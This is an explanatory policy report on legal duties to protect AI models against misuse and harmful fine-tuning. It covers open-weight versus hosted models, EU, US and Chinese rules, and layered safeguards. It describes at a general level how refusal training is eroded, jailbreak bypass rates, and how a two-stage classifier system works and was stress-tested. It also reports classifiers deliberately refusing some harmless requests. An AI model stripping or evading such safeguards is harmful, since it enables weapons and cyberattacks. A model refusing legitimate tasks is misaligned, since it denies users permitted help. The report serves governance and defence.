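# Legal duties to protect AI models against misuse and unsafe modification, and the lack of agreed methods

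## Model weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

Laws and bills increasingly require AI developers to protect their models against misuse, and some also cover versions that other people have altered. How much a developer can do about misuse or altered versions depends on whether it keeps the model on its own servers or publishes it as files that anyone can download. Once the files are public, the developer loses most of its usual controls, and researchers have not agreed on what can replace them.

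### How developers build a model and its safeguards

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Weights are the numbers that represent these strengths, and they determine how the model behaves. Training sets the weights. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the second *International AI Safety Report*, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

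Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A company might fine-tune a general model on radiological images to make it better at reading scans, for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. Developers also use fine-tuning for refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. The model's tendency to refuse is spread through the same weights that store its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so no one can lock it separately, and later training can change it.

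An external filter is a separate program that checks a user's request before the model receives it, or checks the answer before the user sees it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and other software. Filters are part of the system, so someone who copies only the weights gets the refusal training but not the filters. The word "safeguard" covers refusal training, filters and any other measure meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm, including monitoring and banning users.

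### Misuse and unsafe modification

Misuse means using a model as it is to do harm, while unsafe modification means changing a model so that it becomes dangerous. The two often occur together, since a person who wants help with an attack may first remove the model's refusals, but either can happen alone.

In a September 2026 case of misuse without modification, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports. The scientists were customers using a model that Anthropic runs itself, and the danger came from their requests. ABC7's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) adds that the company also blocked attempts at cyberattacks and surveillance.

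Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe when nobody intends harm. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared models before and after other developers fine-tuned them, mostly for medical work, and measured how often each gave unsafe answers to high-risk medical questions. The rate rose by 59.6 percentage points for UltraMedical, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Its developers wanted to improve its clinical knowledge, and their training data contained no explicit safety material.

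Harmful fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards or adds dangerous abilities, on purpose or by accident. Someone with the weights can deliberately retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warns that people can do this quickly and cheaply. Most users have neither the skill nor the motive, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so the concern is a small and determined group.

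Accidental erosion of safeguards involves a much larger group, because it can happen to anyone who adapts a model. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same effect with data on school mathematics, sentence sentiment and computer code, and a steeper decline when harmful examples were mixed in. The paper treats the effect as a form of forgetting, in which new training overwrites some of what the model learned earlier.

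*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned 138 models to test what happens when a company trains models on its customers' harmless data. Most runs used only 1,600 examples. In 84 of the 138 models, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. A simple statistical test on the models' internal activity could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so the models kept the distinction but acted on it less.

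Larger models have no obvious protection against becoming less safe when fine-tuned. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two general models with medical versions built from them. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller pair and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger, although two pairs are too few to establish a trend. Keeping the weights private does not prevent the problem if customers can still fine-tune the model through the developer's interface. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune but not download, produced threats and sexual insults after training on a standard set of instructions, which the original model had not done. The fine-tuned version still refused many harmful requests, so a test that only counted refusals would have missed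 part of the problem.

Developers can sometimes avoid eroding a model's safety when they fine-tune it. Aloe-Beta, a medical model in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, became safer with fine-tuning, and its unsafe rate fell from 59.7% to 23.9%. Its developers had mixed safety examples with the clinical ones. The comparison slightly overstates their success because they started from a base model, which had only been pre-trained and had much room to improve. Still, it suggests that the people who adapt a model have some control over its safety.

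Those people often have no connection to the original developer. Public sites host many derivative models, which are made by changing another developer's model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) calls this a supply-chain risk because an organisation may deploy a derivative without repeating the original's safety training, and may not know what the previous owner did to the model.

### Hosted and open-weight models

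A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and change. Many people call such models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues think "open-weight" is usually more accurate, because most developers publish the weights without the training code or data.

Whoever runs a model decides whether its filters stay on. The developer runs a hosted model, but users can run an open-weight model themselves and trivially disable any filter published with it. UK AISI still sees some value in publishing filters with the weights, because they guard against accidents and unsophisticated abusers, and other companies can build them into their products. Refusal training is only somewhat harder to remove. In July 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested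 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The model appeared potentially better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. CAISI added that this result applied only to prompts, and that people who host the model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however robust they are.

Anthropic could block the scientists because their requests passed through its own service. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the developer receives none of the requests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes such copies as beyond monitoring. A developer can no longer monitor all use once it releases the weights, which can be some time after it opens the model to users. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer,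 opened Kimi K3 to users as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July.

The developer of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every user at once. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and people who find the flaw useful have good reason to keep the old one.

Hosted and open-weight models differ most in whether they can be withdrawn. A developer can switch a hosted model off, but Bengio and colleagues write that there is no way to recall all the copies of an open-weight model. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can take down the files. That stops many casual users, but a determined one can find a copy elsewhere or may have saved one already. If a hosted model's weights were stolen, its developer could also be unable to recall every copy. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed,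 publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

Hosting a model does not make it safe. According to the same report, people who try to get around the safeguards of current systems still succeed at a high rate. Hosting gives developers a chance to notice misuse and respond, but some will do this better than others.

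### What open weights are good for

The features that make open-weight models hard to control are also why people want them. A hospital or law firm can run one on its own machines, which keeps confidential data in the building and prevents a supplier from altering or retiring a model the work depends on. Developers can adapt one to a minority language that no large company serves. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which some kinds of safety research require, and UK AISI says open models make the market less concentrated. They also tend to be cheap. In UK AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. Open-weight models help defenders as well as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*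 reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and that the company's chief executive expects such tools to stop many more attacks. A critic in the same article thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

### How close open-weight models are to the best hosted models

These problems matter to legislators largely because open-weight models are only months, not years, behind the best hosted models. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in cyber capability, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

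The two ends of the July estimate come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On longer exercises, in which a model has to attack a simulated network from start to finish, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months before it. One of these exercises has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI puts less weight on the longer exercises because it has only a few of them and the simulated networks have no active defenders. It also thinks it may have slightly underrated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The estimate covers only cyber capability, not other fields such as biology.

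Other measurements show a similar lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put the cyber capability of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, level with that of the best hosted models six to seven months earlier.

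Openly available models can become much more capable while staying the same number of months behind the best hosted models, because the hosted models keep improving. In spring 2026 the best hosted models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had recorded. That summer Kimi K3 was still well behind them. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. By December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a hosted model from June, on three new and better-protected simulated networks. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same while openly available models have become more capable.

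The safeguards on these models have not kept pace with their capabilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They found that the same techniques failed against Claude, but that result deserves some caution because they work for Anthropic, which develops Claude and competes with Zhipu AI. In earlier tests by the two government institutes, Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

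UK AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best hosted models before similar abilities become available without the same protections. The gap also affects how much harm one can fairly attribute to a release. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing tools and models, and it is smaller when a comparable model is already free to download. Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of releases can greatly increase the total risk even if each adds an acceptable amount.

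Rules written for hosted models tend to assume that the developer keeps control of the model. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues for developing more open-weight models in the United States, but expects them to need different safety rules because users can change the weights and developers cannot recall them. An open-weight developer can choose the training data, test the model, build safeguards into the weights, or decide not to publish, but it can do very little about the copies after release. This leaves open what a law can require of a developer who gives up control at release.

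## What laws and bills require of developers

None of the laws in force in the European Union, the United States or China specifies how a developer should keep a safeguard working after someone else has changed the model. They impose more general duties to publish information, run tests, reduce risk or get permission before release. Most leave the choice of safeguard to the developer, and very few specify how well it must work.

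### Binding law, voluntary codes and proposals

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is binding. Article 55 sets duties for developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and publishing the weights does not exempt it. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, on 2 August 2026, under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can demand information or access to a model, order a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

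The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is voluntary. A developer can sign it and use it to show compliance with the Act, or show compliance another way. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a developer has met its legal obligations.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models, the most advanced AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Congress is considering several proposals but has passed none, and the White House relies on a voluntary agreement with six companies.

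China has had binding rules on public AI services since August 2023. A standards committee, TC260, supplies the technical detail in documents that are formally only recommendations.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Main duty | Technique, level or developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Test, mitigate, report incidents | No technique; tests must reflect the state of the art |
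| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Test and mitigate | Examples only; safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" |
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework | Developer's choice |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, effective January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework | Developer's choice |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Safety framework, transparency, incident reports | Built around a safety framework |
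| China's Interim Measures | In force | Security assessment, filing, action on illegal content | No fixed technique or level |
| TC260 standard | Recommended | Test answers and refusals | Numerical levels, for the service as offered |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Hire outside auditors | No published level |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Draft guidance | Assess and manage misuse | Developer's choice |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent evaluation | No binding federal standards |
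| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release | Regulator decides |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing | Government sets the level |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | No text published by mid-September; talks then stalled | Design to prevent catastrophe | Developer's choice, as reported |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Reasonable care | Developer's choice, open to challenge in court |

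### Duties to disclose

Lawmakers have agreed most readily on requiring developers to write down their safety plans. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks.

California's SB 53 is the clearest example. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU figure, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of damage.

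The definition covers only certain ways of causing that harm, including expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon and cyberattacks that the model conducts with no meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack might therefore fall outside the definition if a person directed it closely and used the model as a tool, even though much of the concern about open-weight models is about this kind of use.

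The framework required by SB 53 must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations, uses outside assessors and decides whether to release a model. The developer chooses what to promise in the framework, and the law sets no minimum, but the promises are legally binding. If the developer breaks them, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, looks at the law a year after it passed and expects California's choices in implementing it to affect AI governance elsewhere.

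SB 53 mentions modification directly in two places, and both fit hosted models better than open-weight ones. First, the developer's framework has to cover the security of "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer, a requirement that no longer applies once the developer publishes the weights. Second, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include unauthorised modification of the weights that leads to death or injury, which usually wouldn't cover someone who fine-tunes a published model under an open licence, because the licence permits changes. The developer would still have to report a resulting catastrophe, because the law separately covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises.

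In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the text close to California's law. The final law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

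In the EU, developers give the detailed information to the regulator, not the public. A company that signs the Code sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market. The report must describe every safety mitigation, explain how it meets the Code's robustness requirement, and state its limitations. For an open-weight model, an honest account of the limitations would have to include what happens when someone retrains it. The company must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

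### Duties to test

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The wording implies that standard protocols exist, but researchers have not agreed on one for testing safeguards under fine-tuning.

The European Commission's Code is more specific. Companies that sign it must check how well their mitigations withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking. They have to consider whether a mitigation works as planned, whether anyone has circumvented it, and how likely it is to become less effective. The evaluators need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and they must be at least as good at drawing out its capabilities as the people who might misuse it. They also need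 enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Independent outsiders must test the model too, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

The Code does not indicate how large a fine-tuning attack the tests should include. It does describe the outsiders who might try to steal unreleased weights, as a group comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. It has no similar description of a person who downloads the weights and retrains them. One company could test its safeguards against a few hundred training examples and another against a hundred thousand, and both could argue that they had followed the Code.

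TC260 does set numerical levels elsewhere, for how a model responds to test questions. Its 2024 document on basic security requirements for generative AI services, which later became a recommended national standard, tells providers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

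These figures show that a standards body can set a pass mark for refusals. They give a regulator little evidence of resistance to modification, because providers test the service as offered, not a retrained copy. TC260's list also mainly covers content risks, such as political material, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, guidance from September 2025, warns that open models can make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but it sets no test for preventing this.

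The main US guidance on misuse is voluntary and has remained a draft. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the second version of NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in January 2025. It advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, and manage it before release. It also advises them to consider marginal risk. The draft gives examples of safeguards and leaves developers to choose ones that are proportionate to the risk.

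The White House addresses testing in an accord that President Trump signed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company has until the end of December to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor to do the same. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord carries no penalty for a missed deadline, and *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". No Chinese company signed the accord, so it does not cover the developers of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

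### Duties to reduce the risk

A developer can disclose and test thoroughly and still release a model whose safeguards can be removed in a few hours. Only a duty to mitigate, or a power to stop the release, addresses this risk directly.

Article 55 requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", but it does not list acceptable mitigations or define how much risk may remain. The Code partly fills these gaps. In Commitment 5, companies promise appropriate safety mitigations throughout the model's life, and the measure under it requires these to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". This is the closest any instrument in the table comes to requiring tamper resistance, meaning that undoing a safeguard by changing the model itself should take considerable effort.

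What counts as sufficient depends partly on how the company releases the model, because it must take its "release and distribution strategy" into account. A strict reading of this requirement for open-weight developers fits the rest of the text better than reading it as a concession to them for having fewer tools available. Commitment 5 is meant to keep the risk acceptable, and a company that publishes the weights cannot count on filters or monitoring to make up for a weak safeguard inside the model. The Code also lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of systemic risk.

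Its examples of mitigations, which are not a required list, include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and giving access in stages. Some of these work only while the developer hosts the model. Staged access can mean not offering the weights for download at first, so a company can treat the timing of publication as a safeguard.

How much a company has to do under the Code also depends on the state of the art, which the Code defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A company therefore cannot defend a weak safeguard by showing that its competitors use it too. According to the recitals, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The standard changes as research advances, and the best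 known technique is the state of the art even if it fails against a modest fine-tuning attack.

The second is the rule on acceptable risk, under which a company that used the best available technique and still found the risk too high could not release the model. Under Commitment 4, a company may release a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people circumventing or disabling the mitigations. If they are not, it must take measures that can include restricting the release, withholding the model or recalling it. Recall does little once people have copied the weights, so an open-weight developer has to determine whether the risks are acceptable before publishing them.

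However, the company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must define measurable levels of risk, usually in terms of what the model can do, and justify them to the AI Office. The Code gives no common threshold, so "sufficiently robust" means robust enough to meet a standard that the company has proposed and the regulator has not rejected.

In the recitals, signatories recognise that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". If a company can show that another method is more efficient and provides equal or better safety, that method should count as an advance in the state of the art and merit consideration for wider use. This leaves room for future techniques, but it requires some way to compare safeguards, which is difficult without an agreed test.

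The Code's separate commitment on security, which protects the weights from theft, ends when the developer makes them public. It does not apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download. The reasoning resembles the marginal-risk argument, since stealing the weaker model would give a thief little that they could not already download. Commitment 5, which covers safety mitigations, has no matching exemption.

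California came close to imposing a broader duty in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" to implement appropriate safeguards to prevent the models and their derivatives from causing or materially enabling critical harm. Such harm included weapons causing mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. Reasonable care, a familiar standard in negligence law, leaves the method to the developer and lets a court decide afterwards whether the developer did enough.

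SB 1047 would also have required developers to have reasonable protections against "misuse of, or unsafe post-training modifications of" a model before they began training it. That duty covered derivative models only if the developer controlled them, and the requirement to be able to shut a model down had a similar limit. The duty of reasonable care had no such limit, so it could have applied to copies that others had altered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires developers to describe their safeguards but has no general duty of care.

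A similar idea returned in the US Senate in 2026, in a draft by senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on the draft. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. As reported, the duty covers the aim of the design rather than the result, so an open-weight developer could meet it more easily than a guarantee about altered copies of its model.

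The Senate draft would apply only to models with the most advanced capabilities, and the report named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies that have such models. The leading open-weight models trail these by several months, so the draft might not cover them, depending on how the senators defined the group. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

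China's mitigation duties are already in force, but they apply to services. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report the matter to the authorities. If the provider finds a user breaking the law with the service, it must act against that user, for example by restricting or ending access. These duties depend on the provider being able to see what users do. The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not clearly apply to a company that only publishes weights for others to run, and they have little effect on users abroad.

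### Approval before release

For an open-weight model, a power to block the release has an advantage over a power to recall it, because the regulator can act while the developer still has the only copies.

China's rules already work somewhat like this for public services. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews general-purpose chatbots before their public launch. The approval applies to the service, and providers use TC260's numerical tests to prepare for the review.

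A US executive order set up federal reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call reports in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The reviews are voluntary on paper but may carry more weight in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a licensing bill now in the Senate would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Without a statute, though, it is hard to see what would compel a developer to wait for the result of a review.

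Under three proposals in Congress, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws. They differ in who tests the models and who decides what is safe enough.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought that suspending state laws made it harmful overall. The two sponsors introduced the oversight provisions as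 a separate bill on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That bill would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues point out that it contains no binding federal safety standards. The earlier draft would at least have defined "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

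Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026 according to Targeted News Service, would create a full licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent organisations for evaluations.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy released it as a discussion draft in the same week, and Maloy's support makes it the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the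 strongest of the three, partly because CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities".

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act goes furthest in shifting the decision about what is safe enough from the developer to the government. The government would have to make that decision even for models whose safeguards anyone can change by retraining, and it would need enough staff to test each model in time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's June commentary on an earlier blueprint for federal oversight, warned that such a gate would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI's capacity allows. It added that, with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

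Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act now, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders to halt a model would begin almost immediately. If open-weight developers stay about as far behind as they are now, they could match today's best hosted models and publish the weights well before the new standards applied.

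## Safeguards on models the developer hosts

Developers have converged most on how to protect the models they host. NIST's draft guidance leaves the choice of safeguards to developers, but the leading companies have chosen similar ones. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the protections on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. Developers generally layer several imperfect safeguards so that if a request gets past one, the next may still catch it, an approach the update calls "defence in depth".

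Layering safeguards helps only if they fail on different requests. Two filters that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes were unrelated, but still one in ten if they always missed the same requests. For this reason, OpenAI keeps the training that teaches its models to refuse separate from its filters.

### From refusal training to rapid patching

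Refusal training is the innermost layer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model with the outer layers switched off, using prompts that other AI systems had generated to get around refusals. GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts in the most severe biological category, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3%. The comparison favours the new model because OpenAI chose prompts that had worked on older ones. But half of the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used in training, so the improvement is more than memorisation. In the cybersecurity category, about one prompt in twelve still succeeded against GPT-6 Astra.

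The filters around the model are AI systems called classifiers. Anthropic and OpenAI both run them in two stages, with a quick check on all traffic and a slower, more accurate one on whatever looks suspicious. The quick check can be a probe, a simple statistical test on the model's internal activity while it writes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes this arrangement for cybersecurity. On most interfaces, requests the classifiers flag go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets a reply but can't use the newer model's skill at attacking computer systems.

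Many cybersecurity tasks are useful to both attackers and defenders, so the developer has to decide which ones to block. Anthropic sorts them into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers then reaches low-risk material first, but honest users are refused help with some legitimate tasks.

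Account monitoring can catch misuse that filters checking one conversation at a time can miss. OpenAI gives any account that crosses a risk threshold a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human one, and can then restrict, suspend or ban the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. Many people reach a model through another company's product, so OpenAI lets its business customers label each end user. OpenAI can then act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

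Identity checks let developers give vetted professionals capabilities that they withhold from everyone else. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of a set of cyber defence tasks with ordinary safeguards and 92% with the settings for vetted defenders. In these tasks, defenders need a working demonstration that a flaw is exploitable. A stolen vetted account would therefore be much more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, and OpenAI requires individual vetted members to turn on extra account security.

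Rapid patching is the last layer, for attacks that get past all the others. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers soon got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

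People disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen the Amazon report, called the government's response "way out of line" with what the report contained, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release, and that Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak.

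The industry had no agreed way to settle such arguments, so Anthropic and several partners are drafting a severity scale from 0 to 4. The scale considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack needs, and how easy the technique is to find. The rating therefore depends partly on what other tools are available. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. On this logic, a jailbreak of a hosted model also becomes less serious once an open-weight model can do the same work.

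### A published test of a classifier system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a fine-tuned smaller Claude model. For those exchanges, the system blocks the answer if a weighted sum of the two scores (0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier) is too high. Both stages judge an answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless by itself. The combination works better than two ordinary classifiers, probably because a probe and a classifier tend to make different mistakes.

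Anthropic put the system through a stress test, in which evaluators try to defeat a safeguard within a stated budget. It offered outsiders a bounty for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that works across most harmful questions in a field. The testers had eight target questions. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many marking criteria as an unprotected model's answer. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They took 30 hours to discover the one serious weakness, an approach that worked on more than five of the questions. No approach worked on all eight.

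The paper compares the new system with three earlier designs:

| Design | Attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
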